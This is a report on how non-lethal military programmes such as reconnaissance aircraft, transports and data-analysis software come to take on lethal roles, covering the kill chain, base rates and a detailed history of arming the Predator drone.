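# How often non-lethal military technologies become lethal, and what that implies for military AI

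## What counts as a benign military programme drifting into a lethal role?

Armed forces buy a lot of equipment that is not weaponry, such as cameras, cargo aircraft, rescue vehicles, bomb-disposal robots and office software. Some of it later carries weapons or helps to pick targets. In this report, a benign programme is a military programme that its sponsors introduced and publicly described as having no part in applying lethal force. A programme has a lethal role if it carries or guides a weapon, or helps to choose or locate what a weapon will strike. A benign programme drifts when it takes on a lethal role after its introduction.

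Drift is similar to what legal scholars call function creep. *The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper role that transforms the system without being noticed and is therefore open to dispute. Drift includes only changes to lethal roles, but it applies to aircraft and vehicles as well as databases, and it can happen in full public view.

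The definition counts advice about targets as a lethal role, even when a person makes the final choice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, classifies it the same way. Its six scenarios combine different levels of lethality and automation, and one is "lethal decision support".

### The kill chain in one strike

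"Kill chain" is an informal military term for the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The air strike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, on 7 June 2006 is a useful example because officials and journalists described it almost minute by minute.

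*Find* means detecting something that may turn out to be a target. According to Defense Media Network's *JSOC and the Hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi*, a detainee interrogated in May 2006 revealed the Baghdad address of Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, Sheikh Abd al-Rahman, who visited Zarqawi every seven to ten days. Reconnaissance drones then watched the adviser's home around the clock.

*Fix* means confirming what and where the target is, precisely enough to permit an attack. On 7 June operators followed al-Rahman through two changes of vehicle to a two-storey house near the town of Hibhib. Shortly after 5 p.m. one of them watched on a drone's video feed as a heavyset man in black walked out to check the road and went back in. Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal, the special operations commander, recognised him as Zarqawi.

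*Track* means watching the target continuously. If the operators lose the target, they must go back to fixing or even finding it. In this case most of the tracking came before the fix, because the drones followed one man to locate another. The doctrine allows the steps to overlap, repeat and run in parallel.

*Target* means choosing the desired effect, matching a weapon to it and obtaining approval. Commanders ruled out a ground assault. In Garamone's *Zarqawi air strike shows aerial flexibility, general says*, officials said they did not know how well the house was defended, and that its isolation made harm to bystanders unlikely. Two F-16 fighters were nearby, searching roads for buried bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Continuous "Air Umbrella"* reports that such missions last about six hours and include two or more mid-air refuellings. Tankers kept the jets within reach of the house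 in both accounts of the strike. In Garamone's, both jets had refuelled from a KC-10 before controllers redirected them. In Defense Media Network's, one was still refuelling when the order came, so the other attacked alone.

*Engage* means ordering and carrying out the attack. The F-16 flew over the house once without bombing because the controller had worded the order wrongly. At 6:11 p.m. it dropped a 500-pound bomb. Minutes later it dropped a second, using coordinates that satellite surveillance had helped to supply.

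*Assess* means checking the result. Coalition soldiers reached the site at 6:40. *A long trail to finding Zarqawi*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that they identified him by his fingerprints, facial features, scars and tattoos. *Zarqawi Survived Air Strike, Died Shortly After*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports six people confirmed dead, three of them women.

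A camera is therefore used at four steps in the chain (find, fix, track and assess), and a bomb at one. Supply contributes earlier and less visibly. The Air Force doctrine mentions tanker support in its advice on preparing for unplanned targets, and lists available fuel and munitions among the factors that decide which aircraft gets the job. Air Force Materiel Command, which is responsible for buying and maintaining Air Force equipment, claimed some of the credit the next day. *AFMC delivers capability that helps take out Zarqawi* (2006) pointed to the command's upkeep of the F-16 and to its munitions centre, which had tripled production of one of the two bomb types for the war in Iraq.

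Under the definition above, the drones had a lethal role that day because they located the bombs' targets. The F-16 had one too, but it had been a weapon from the start and so could not drift. The tanker and the repair depot had no lethal role, even though the strike needed the tanker as much as it needed the drones. If every necessary contribution counted, payroll and catering would too, and every military programme would be lethal from its first day, leaving no drift to measure. This narrower definition leaves out people who maintain the bombs and who may reasonably feel involved in their use.

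The phrase "kill chain" in a contract or briefing also does not show that a programme has taken on a lethal role, because the same doctrine applies the chain's six steps to airdrops and information operations.

### Routes into a lethal role

The most visible route is arming, in which someone fits a weapon to a machine that entered service without one, as the US Air Force did with the Predator reconnaissance drone. Arming is attractive because, according to military doctrine, an aircraft that can both detect and attack a target may find it and fix its position almost at once, then attack without lengthy coordination. Arming also leaves evidence, such as mounting points, test firings and purchase orders for missiles, so outsiders can usually tell when it happened.

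In targeting support, a system's output begins to feed strikes while the system itself stays the same. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts and picks out objects such as vehicles. With the same software, a detected vehicle might go onto a map for a convoy planner or onto a list of things to bomb. Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses with separate problems. They add that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters more. The dispute over Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with AI, was about this kind of change. The same change can also affect equipment that nobody bought for intelligence work, since Air Force doctrine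 welcomes "non-traditional" sources of data in the find, fix and track steps of targeting.

Drift can also begin when a second service, an ally or another agency takes over a technology and uses it in ways its first owner never announced. The result will still be a weapon mounted on a machine or information used in a strike, but the organisation that gave the original assurances no longer controls how the technology is used. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that such shifts are normal for algorithmic systems, because their builders design them for repurposing. His main case is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which collects biometric data from aid recipients and took on Palantir to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The agency said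 that Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz considers the fear a real and dangerous effect in itself. The case would still not count as drift, because nobody had approved, built or carried out a lethal use.

### Decision, capability and use

Those three verbs correspond to the stages at which one can date drift. The decision is the approval of the lethal role, capability is a working lethal system, and use is the first attack with it.

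A programme can drift into a lethal role by decision, by capability or by use, and these can happen years apart. A hypothetical surveillance drone might enter service in 2005, get the defence minister's approval for missiles in 2010, hit a target on a test range in 2013, and still not have fired at anyone by 2026. It would have drifted by decision after five years and by capability after eight, but not by use. Researchers should count decisions if they want to know how often governments abandon a promise of restraint. Counting use is better for finding out how often such drones kill people, and it gives a lower figure because it leaves out cases like this one. The stages can also come in a different order, since soldiers sometimes improvise a use that headquarters approves afterwards.

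Targeting support goes through the same stages in a less tangible form: permission to use its output in choosing targets, a working link to the people who choose them, and the first attack that relies on that output. All three can stay secret for years.

The best-developed example of counting by stages comes from nuclear history. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) examines whether civil nuclear power leads countries to the bomb, using a coding by the political scientist Christopher Way. A country *explores* nuclear weapons when it seriously considers building them. It *pursues* them when it takes an important step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment with no other purpose. It *acquires* them when it has them. Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia had nuclear power programmes and explored the bomb but did not pursue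 it. They count as failures of restraint if the threshold is exploration, but as successes if it is pursuit.

### Explanations that look alike from outside

A programme that starts harmless may become lethal in any of three ways. The sponsors may have been sincere about its original purpose, then changed their plans because of a war, a cheaper component or a new commander. They may have kept a lethal role open from the beginning, by paying for spare payload capacity or a convertible design, without committing themselves to it. Or they may have intended the lethal role all along and understated the programme's purpose.

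Without the archives, it is hard to tell a nuclear programme that drifted towards weapons from one that was meant to keep the option open or to serve as cover. An observer with only the press releases would have seen Sweden, France and South Africa developing electricity. Sweden launched its energy programme in the late 1940s explicitly to lay the ground for a weapon, and planners described the plutonium as a side effect of generating power, but Sweden never took up the option. By the 1960s its reactors depended on American heavy water, and the cheaper reactor type it was turning to would need American enriched uranium, which gave Washington leverage against a bomb. France chose a reactor design that suited weapons-grade plutonium and did build the bomb. South Africa cited its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that went on to produce uranium for weapons, which looks much more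 like cover.

Military sponsors have a motive to describe their programmes as mildly as possible, because public support is consistently higher for non-lethal uses of military AI than for lethal ones, as Jungherr and colleagues found. This doesn't mean that any given sponsor is lying, and Kornweitz's point about repurposing suggests that software ordinarily leaves the option of a lethal use open. The useful evidence of a programme's original purpose comes from before its public launch, such as requirement documents, wiring for weapons and early budget lines.

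The distinction matters less to an engineer or a supplier deciding whether to join than it does to a historian. Under all three explanations, the engineer or supplier ends up working on a lethal system after hearing that it was something else. The count therefore has to classify each programme by its initial public description, and note the most likely explanation where documents permit. A high rate of drift would then show that the label "non-lethal" poorly predicts later use, but not that sponsors usually change their minds.

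### Base rates and the cases nobody writes about

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an event happened. Forecasters start with it, then consider the details of the new case. The reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to count. Most of the argument is about which class to use, because "military drones", "unarmed drones sold to small air forces" and "military software" will give different rates, and a new AI programme resembles each of them in some respects.

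Even with the class settled, counting only the cases people remember gives the wrong rate. Suppose that 100 programmes begin as benign and 10 are later armed. Military histories cover all 10, because arming a scout plane is a notable event, but only 5 of the 90 that were never armed. A reader of those histories finds 15 programmes, 10 of them armed, and concludes that the rate is 67% when it is actually 10%.

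The size of the error follows from a simple relation:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of armed cases recorded ÷ share of unarmed cases recorded)

The true odds that a programme becomes armed are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The histories include 100% of the armed cases and about 5.6% of the others, a ratio of 18. Multiplying the true odds by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is an apparent rate of 67%. If the histories had covered half of the uneventful programmes, the apparent rate would have been 10 out of 55, or 18%. Searching for uneventful programmes would therefore improve the estimate much more than adding another famous armed aircraft.

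### Miller's count of countries where nothing happened

Miller's study examines the link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Officials and analysts have warned since the 1940s that power reactors would spread nuclear weapons, and the well-known cases seem to support them. Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor came online, 10 had a power programme at some point during the effort.

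We can also count from the countries that had reactors. Miller lists 28 countries that had a power reactor in operation or under construction and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had an energy programme before a weapons programme. So 5 of 33 countries, or about 15%, started a weapons programme after an energy programme. The 28 are not fully independent cases, since the list includes Czechoslovakia and both of its successor states. Some of the five are also doubtful. Iran had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons effort began, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

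The share of countries that started a weapons programme doesn't reflect how long each country had the opportunity to do so. Miller therefore also counts country-years, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and compares the annual chance of starting one with and without nuclear power.

| What counts as an energy programme | Annual chance without one | Annual chance with one | p-value |
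|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) | 0.17% (592) | 0.70 |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) | 0.51% (780) | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nuclear power made no difference. Under the broader definition, the risk is more than twice as high with nuclear power, while under the narrower one it is slightly lower. Both results rest on very few programme starts, with four in 780 observations (0.51%) under the broader definition and one in 592 (0.17%) under the narrower.

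Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which might by itself make a bomb more likely. Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of nuclear power with three sets of controls. He measured pursuit a year after the reactors to avoid counting reactors built for a weapons programme as its cause. The estimated effect of nuclear power was negative in seven models and statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 95% level in all nine. Among the models that control for industry and income, the result least favourable to his thesis was a 40% increase in the odds of pursuit. In that same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller concedes that the tests have little statistical power because pursuit is so rare. The study is therefore much better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one.

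Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear power and weapons to politics. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, and they depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in 14.8% of its assessments where the country had a power programme, against 51.5% where it did not. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of country-years with nuclear power and 8.9% without. Miller suggests that the fear of reactors leading to weapons may have partly prevented that outcome, because it led governments to build these restraints. The low rate under such close supervision is therefore a poor guide to how often a technology that nobody inspects would be turned into a weapon.

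The choice of reference class matters here too. Matthew Fuhrmann had earlier counted civil nuclear cooperation agreements and found that they did make weapons programmes more likely. More than twenty countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Both findings can be right, since they describe different sets of countries.

### The counting rules

This report counts a programme if a military introduced it and publicly described it as having no part in applying lethal force. A drone bought to watch a border qualifies, but one bought to correct artillery fire does not, because its announced job was locating targets. When several countries buy the same unarmed machine, each buyer is a separate case, since each makes its own decision about weapons. The count excludes proposals that never reached service or a signed contract, and civilian products that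 no military adopted.

The observation period for each programme begins when it enters service or, for a purchase from abroad, when the buyer signs the contract. It ends when the programme drifts into a lethal role. Decision, capability and use are dated separately wherever the evidence allows. So are arming and targeting support, because a reconnaissance aircraft may guide other aircraft's bombs for years before it carries its own. Miller returns a country to his data if it abandons its weapons programme. This report drops a programme after its first drift and does not add it back, even if the military later removes the weapons.

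If no drift occurs, the count of years stops when the military retires or cancels the programme, or when observation ends. A programme still running when observation ends is a censored case, meaning that it had not drifted when last seen and its final outcome is unknown. Each record needs to include the number of years observed as well as the outcome, because thirty years without drift are much better evidence of restraint than two. Researchers can use these records to calculate a hazard rate, the chance per year that a programme which has not yet drifted will do so.

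A programme counts as having no known drift if the public record shows no lethal role. The record is fairly reliable on whether a system was armed, since missiles under a wing are hard to hide for long. It is not reliable on targeting support, which is easier to hide, so any rate calculated from open sources will probably be too low.

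## How did reconnaissance aircraft, helicopters and cargo planes come to carry weapons?

Aircraft are the oldest cases of non-lethal technology being armed, and some of the best documented. In 1911, an Italian pilot dropped grenades nine days after his army's first reconnaissance flight of the Italo-Turkish War. American forces flew the C-47 as a transport for more than twenty years before they put guns in one. The Predator drone made its first missile strike about six years after it was first deployed. In several of these cases, crews helped find targets for other weapons before their own aircraft were armed.

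### Libya in 1911 and the First World War

Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire on 29 September 1911 and shipped nine aeroplanes to Tripoli, in what is now Libya. The pilots' first job was to gather intelligence behind enemy lines, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*. Aero Club Torino's *The Italo-Turkish War of 1911-1912* dates the first flight, by Captain Carlo Piazza, to 23 October, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Airpower Turns 100* dates it to 25 October.

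The pilots began helping with targeting almost at once, dropping messages onto the decks of Italian warships to tell the gunners where the enemy was. Historic Wings (2012) dates one of these missions to 28 October, when Piazza directed a battleship's fire against the oasis of Zanzur.

On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw three grenades, each about the size of an orange, at an Ottoman camp at Ain Zara, and a fourth at the oasis of Tripoli. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Italian Aviation in WWI* gives the same date but counts only two bombs. A contemporary press report, reprinted on the history blog Airminded (2011), claimed "frightful effects" and a general panic. Historic Wings doubts that we will ever know whether the grenades hurt anyone.

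Sources also disagree about whether Gavotti had orders. The Council on Foreign Relations says he did, while other accounts present the attack as his own idea. If it was his idea, he used the plane to attack before any official decision to do so. Either way, developing the capability took almost no time, because the grenades already existed and he could throw them by hand.

The First World War repeated the sequence on a larger scale. France had been buying aeroplanes since about 1910, and the armies of 1914 valued them mainly as scouts. Scouting worked well enough that each side wanted to stop the other's aeroplanes, and the obvious way to do that was with aeroplanes of its own. On 5 October 1914 Joseph Frantz and Louis Quenault, flying a French Voisin, shot down a German Aviatik near Reims in the first aerial victory. By the summer of 1915 Germany had a fighter whose machine gun fired through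 the spinning propeller.

### Helicopters and transports in Vietnam

In 1955 the US Army chose a Bell design for a new utility helicopter whose main purposes included evacuating wounded soldiers. The helicopter, later called the UH-1 or "Huey", reached Army units in 1959. In 1962 a specially formed Army company took UH-1s armed with machine guns and rockets to Vietnam, where they escorted helicopters carrying troops.

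The Army armed UH-1s to protect transport helicopters, which were easiest to hit as they came in to land. Aeroplanes flew too fast to stay beside the transports, but another helicopter could keep pace and shoot back. Army officers had been testing guns and rockets on older helicopters since the mid-1950s, so an armed UH-1 was foreseeable when the helicopter entered service, even though that wasn't its advertised purpose. The Army then bought a dedicated attack helicopter, the AH-1 Cobra, which used the UH-1's engine and rotor system and reached Vietnam in 1967.

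The C-47, a military version of the DC-3 airliner, went unarmed for much longer. It joined the US Army Air Forces at the end of 1941. In Vietnam, C-47 crews dropped flares at night over outposts under attack so that the defenders and strike pilots could see the attackers. In December 1964 the Air Force took a C-47 gunship, which became the AC-47, into combat with three rapid-fire machine guns pointing out of its left side. The guns were fixed, but the pilot could keep them aimed at a point on the ground by flying a banked left-hand circle around it.

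Flying slowly helped cargo planes defend outposts. They could carry a lot of ammunition and circle for hours, which jets could not do. The Air Force soon armed the C-130, a larger transport that had entered service in December 1956. A C-130 gunship with heavier guns and night sensors began combat trials in Vietnam in September 1967, and its successors are called AC-130s.

How often cargo planes became lethal depends on whether one counts programmes or individual aircraft. The Air Force converted a few dozen C-47s and a few dozen C-130s into gunships, while thousands of others went on carrying cargo. Under this report's rules, the American C-130 programme drifted in 1967, because the service that ran it moved the aircraft into a lethal role. But a mechanic assigned to a C-130 at random would very probably never have worked on a gunship.

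### The Predator as a camera

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo. The Pentagon responded in a July 1993 memo, calling for a drone that could fly 500 miles from its base, stay over an area for at least 24 hours and send back pictures. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of official documents obtained by the journalist Richard Whittle, includes the memo.

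General Atomics first flew the Predator drone in July 1994, and it flew surveillance missions over Bosnia the next year. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) gives the most detailed account of how the Air Force armed it. Whittle describes a flimsy aircraft with a 49-foot wingspan, a four-cylinder engine and a cruising speed of 80 knots. It was designated RQ-1, with the R standing for reconnaissance, and the U.S. Air Force's *Sunsetting the MQ-1 Predator* describes the early version as providing only reconnaissance.

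The Predator was arguably never a benign programme in this report's sense. Clinton wanted to find guns, presumably so that someone could act against them, and an Air Force message of 2000 described the drone's original role as including "target acquisition", which means locating things to attack. The Predator still belongs in the count because its sponsors presented it as a reconnaissance aircraft, but its move into targeting support was a smaller change than the addition of weapons.

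The manufacturer, General Atomics, had weapons in mind from early on. At an air show in 1988 it displayed an earlier aircraft, a flying bomb also called Predator. Thomas Cassidy, who ran the company's aircraft business, told Whittle that he and his colleagues had always thought the later Predator might fire weapons. Its wings had hardpoints, reinforced places for hanging loads, that could each hold up to 100 pounds.

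The Pentagon was less interested than its supplier in keeping a lethal role open for drones. In 1996 Representative Curt Weldon proposed spending $10 million to test precision weapons and a laser designator with a drone such as the Predator, which he called "the next logical step". The Defense Department opposed the proposal, and Congress dropped it.

The Predator began under a Navy-led joint office that Congress had authorised to work only on "nonlethal" drones, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In 1998 the Air Force took full control of the programme and assigned a small office in Dayton, Ohio, called Big Safari to buy and modify the aircraft. Big Safari specialised in altering aircraft quickly, aiming for what its staff called "the 80 percent solution", and was exempt from most of the usual reviews.

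### The laser designator in Kosovo

NATO began bombing Serbian forces on 24 March 1999 to stop their campaign in Kosovo. To protect its pilots from missiles, it kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, where cloud often hid the ground. Predator drones could fly below the cloud and find vehicles, but the strike pilots couldn't see their video, so controllers in Italy watched it and tried to describe each target over the radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) describes pilots being told to look for a building with an orange roof when nearly every roof below them was orange.

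Big Safari provided two remedies. A consultant built a display that showed on a digital map exactly where the Predator's camera was pointing. Then, on 14 April, the Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to fit the aircraft with a laser designator, which marks a target with a spot of laser light for a bomb or a pilot's sensor to follow. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, had suggested adding the designator.

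Engineers found a suitable turret on Navy helicopters and fitted it to the Predator in place of the drone's camera turret. The first full test, on 4 May, went well until the drone's front wheel collapsed on landing, smashing the turret into the runway. This caused an eight-day delay. In a second test on 12 May, fighters dropped four bombs at the laser spot and three hit.

On 2 June a Predator operator tracked a Serbian military vehicle into a barn or garage and marked the building with the drone's laser. An A-10 attack aircraft then dropped a 500-pound bomb on it. This was the first strike guided by a Predator's laser, and it came 49 days after the order for one. Serbia agreed to peace terms the next day, which Whittle treats as a coincidence.

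After the drones returned home, Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat units, removed the laser turrets and put them in storage because the Predator's official requirements did not include a laser. Jumper took over the command in early 2000, asked about the turrets and was furious to learn they had been removed.

### Why a camera attracts a missile

The crew of an unarmed aircraft can watch a target but must wait for someone else to attack it. First, someone has to describe the target, find a free weapon, get approval and bring the weapon within range. This delay matters little when the target is a bridge, but a car may drive away before the weapon arrives.

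A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that targets leave at a steady rate and stay for an hour on average, so that the share still in place after *t* hours is e^(−t). A distant cruise missile that takes three hours to arrive would find about 5% of targets still in place, compared with 85% for a fighter already overhead that takes ten minutes and 98% for a missile on the drone itself that takes one minute. Replacing the cruise missile with the fighter would therefore raise the chance of finding the target in place by about 80 percentage points, and arming the drone would add about another 14.

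The numbers are invented, but they help to distinguish two situations that both led towards an armed Predator. Over Kosovo there were plenty of strike aircraft, but it was hard to tell their pilots where to look, and a laser solved most of that problem. Over Afghanistan in 2000 there were no American strike aircraft, so an armed drone would have removed nearly all of the delay. Jumper favoured arming the Predator because of the Kosovo problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had long wanted to shorten the kill chain.

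Each addition also made the next one easier. The Navy was already using the turret from Kosovo to guide the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile, from its helicopters. By connecting that turret to a Predator, engineers had solved much of the problem of aiming a Hellfire from the drone. They still needed launchers, stronger wings and new software, but the wings already had hardpoints. In 2002, after the Hellfire work, Big Safari adapted the Predator to carry Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and had it in Kuwait 56 days after signing the contract.

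A military may leave an aircraft unarmed even when arming it would cost little. Air Combat Command removed working lasers that it already owned. The Air Force had fired a missile from a Firebee drone in 1971 but never put armed Firebees into service. The Predator benefited from a senior officer who wanted it armed and an office that could do the work without years of reviews.

### The order to arm and its cost

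On 1 May 2000 Air Combat Command announced that it would use the Predator to direct strikes and would begin "weaponizing" drones. At a meeting on 21 June, Jumper heard about three possible weapons. Two of them, a small guided bomb and a miniature cruise missile, were years from production. The third, the Hellfire missile, weighed about 100 pounds, and the Army had thousands in stock. Jumper told Big Safari to plan for the Hellfire. The National Security Archive dates the decision to arm the Predator to the May announcement, while Whittle dates it to the June meeting.

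The June briefing put the cost of integrating the Hellfire with the Predator at $485,000, while a single Predator cost about $3 million, according to the 9/11 Commission. By July the estimate had risen, and Big Safari offered a three-month plan for $1.5 million with high technical risk and a nine-month plan for $1.3 million with medium risk. Jumper told the team to carry out both and found $3 million to fund them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the work used $2.9 million of that, whereas the first conventional estimate had been about $15 million and five years.

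The demonstration cost six times the original figure, but no more than the price of one aircraft. Equipping the fleet cost far more. After the war in Afghanistan began, Congress approved $167.6 million to put Hellfires and new sensor turrets on the existing Predators and to buy four more. Few people needed persuading by then, because the idea had worked in combat.

The main technical worry was that firing the missile might bring down the drone. A Hellfire's exhaust reached 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit, and a standard launcher held the missile until it pushed with 600 pounds of force, enough to tear off a Predator's wing. Engineers planned to weaken the release spring so that it let go at about 235 pounds. They calculated that the missile would be 16 feet beyond the drone's nose within a quarter of a second, too quickly for the exhaust to do serious damage.

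In a dissertation published the same month as Jumper's order, Colonel Thomas Ehrhard, a leading expert on military drones, questioned the Predator's long-term viability. He argued that drones could not take on attack missions until they were as reliable as piloted aircraft. The Air Force armed the Predator despite its poor reliability, which persisted for years.

### The treaty review

Two legal checks interrupted the work. The first was a rule requiring Congress to approve new projects that were not in earlier budget requests. At the end of August 2000, Air Force lawyers forbade hands-on work until Congress gave its approval, which delayed Big Safari by ten days.

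The second concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between roughly 300 and 3,300 miles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled "weapon-delivery vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. An unarmed Predator fell outside this definition because it delivered no weapons, but one carrying a Hellfire seemed to fit it. In September the State Department's lawyers concluded that an armed Predator would be a banned missile. Jumper urged the Air Force's chief of staff not to let that opinion "stand or ripen".

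While a Pentagon committee considered the question, Big Safari was not allowed to attach a missile to a complete Predator. So the engineers took the wings off, rested them on sawhorses, mounted a launcher and a test missile on one, and ran wires from it to the flight computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all the work they were allowed to do. The committee's approval reached them 66 days later, on 22 December. General Atomics had closed for the holidays, so work did not resume until 2 January 2001.

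The written reasons for the approval remain classified. The National Security Archive, drawing on Whittle's later book, credits the approval to an argument by Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, who had worked at the State Department when the treaty was negotiated. Clarke argued that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator was an aircraft with landing gear and was meant to return. This distinction is sensible, but the State Department's reading was also defensible, because "weapon-delivery vehicle" fairly describes an aircraft that delivers missiles. Clarke also wanted an armed Predator for the hunt for Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader.

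The review probably delayed the first test firing by about two months. The team was also waiting for a new sensor turret, due in mid-December, but it could have test-fired without one, since the first two firings in 2001 used a laser on the ground. Whether the review also delayed the first combat shot is harder to judge, because technical work continued right up to September 2001.

### The sightings of bin Laden

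During the legal delays, an Air Force team was flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the CIA. The White House had pushed for these flights after months of argument over who would pay. According to the 9/11 Commission's endnotes, the CIA eventually found $2 million and the Defense Department $2.4 million.

On the first flight, on 7 September 2000, a Predator filmed a tall man in a white robe, with guards around him, at bin Laden's compound near Kandahar. A Predator filmed him there again on 28 September, and analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. The plan was to strike with cruise missiles from submarines in the Arabian Sea, but Whittle reports that no submarine was in position on 28 September.

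Distance was only part of the difficulty. In August the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had written that a confirmed location would not be enough. He also wanted evidence about bin Laden's movements, to be reasonably sure that bin Laden would stay put. An attacker with a slow weapon has to predict where the target will be when the weapon arrives. Most of that prediction is unnecessary if the missile is already overhead.

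The sightings of bin Laden did not lead to the armed Predator, because Jumper gave the order to arm it in June and the filming began in September. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, says Jumper asked for Hellfires because he knew of video of bin Laden and of a cruise-missile strike that arrived too late. But neither Whittle nor the Commission describes a missile launch after either sighting.

The hunt for bin Laden may still have affected the pace. Whittle thinks the sudden urgency in mid-2000 probably came from the White House, and a Pentagon briefing that June listed an "armed UAV" among 13 options for striking al-Qaeda, according to the Commission's endnotes. The idea of arming a UAV seems to have come from Kosovo, but the hunt for bin Laden added a second customer and perhaps a deadline.

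### The Hellfire tests and the argument over who would fire

On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain in California and fired a Hellfire without a live warhead. The missile hit a tank three miles away, and the drone stayed intact. On 16 February a Predator fired a similar missile in flight, and on 21 February, eight months after Jumper's order, it fired a live one.

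The Hellfire missile could hit a tank but was not yet much use against a person. The CIA paid for a mud-brick building on the test range, modelled on bin Laden's house. Hellfires went through its wall and exploded in the ground, so the blast would probably have spared anyone who wasn't very close. According to the Commission, the planned system still could not hit a moving vehicle in mid-2001.

Meanwhile officials argued over who would pay for the armed drones and who would use them. The CIA and the Defense Department each wanted the other to pay for any aircraft that crashed. The CIA was also divided internally. George Tenet, its director, asked who would be in the chain of command and whether political leaders were comfortable with the agency firing missiles outside normal military control. Two senior CIA officials said they would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them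 that neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

On 1 August a committee of deputy department heads concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with a Predator, as an act of self-defence. It left the department heads to decide who would authorise and fire the missile. They met on 4 September, agreed that the weapon was needed but not ready, and left that decision open.

The 9/11 Commission found that this quarrelling did little to slow or speed the arming. In the Commission's *Staff Statement 7*, Air Force managers said that technical problems had set their timetable and that some were still unsolved on 11 September. The managers may have been reluctant to admit that anyone had held them up, but the record of failed and repeated tests supports their account. If the engineers had finished in the spring, however, the unanswered question of who would fire might have become the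 main cause of delay.

The prospect of an armed Predator kept the unarmed one out of Afghanistan. Clarke wanted to resume reconnaissance flights in the spring of 2001, but Tenet and officers on the Joint Staff objected that the Taliban might shoot down a scarce aircraft or learn of the armed version before it arrived. The CIA agreed to resume unarmed flights only after the meeting on 4 September.

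### The first shot

After the attacks of 11 September, a transport aircraft collected three modified Predators and their support team from California. *UAS Weapons*, a textbook chapter on drones, dates their arrival overseas to 16 September and their first flight over Afghanistan, without missiles, to 18 September. Armed flights needed the host country's approval, which came 19 days later, on 7 October. The first armed mission took place that day.

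That night the crew followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his home in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. In practice, the answer to Tenet's question was that the American commander in the war, General Tommy Franks, gave the order to fire, and an Air Force crew led by Big Safari carried it out from a control station in the CIA's car park in Virginia. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, whom the crew took to be Omar's bodyguards.

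The Predator had been in the field for about five years before the decision to arm it. The armed version was ready eight months after that decision and was first used seven and a half months later. Jumper told the Commission that he would be "shocked" if anyone could find a faster project since the 1980s.

Arming Predators soon became standard. On 12 December 2001 Jumper, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator. In 2002 the service changed the designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, with M for multi-role. Big Safari had also spent part of November 2001 sending the Predator's video straight to the crew of the AC-130 gunship. Afghan fighters were scattering when they heard the gunship's engines, and the video let the crew work out their aim from farther away.

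### How long each change took

The intervals below run from the first unarmed service to the first use in an attack.

| Aircraft and user | Lethal role | First unarmed service | First lethal use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, Italy | Directing naval gunfire | 23 October 1911 | 28 October 1911 | 5 days |
| Aeroplanes, Italy | Dropping grenades | 23 October 1911 | 1 November 1911 | 9 days |
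| UH-1, United States | Machine guns and rockets | 1959 | 1962 | About 3 years |
| Aeroplanes, France | Shooting down aircraft | About 1910 | 1914 | About 4 years |
| Predator, United States | Marking targets by laser | 1995 | 2 June 1999 | About 4 years |
| Predator, United States | Hellfire missiles | 1995 | 7 October 2001 | About 6 years |
| C-130, United States | Side-firing guns | 1956 | 1967 | About 11 years |
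| C-47, United States | Side-firing guns | 1941 | 1964 | About 23 years |

The Italian intervals start with the first flight of the war and would be longer if they started when the army bought its aeroplanes. The Predator's laser date is also late, because controllers had already been trying for weeks to talk pilots onto targets using its video.

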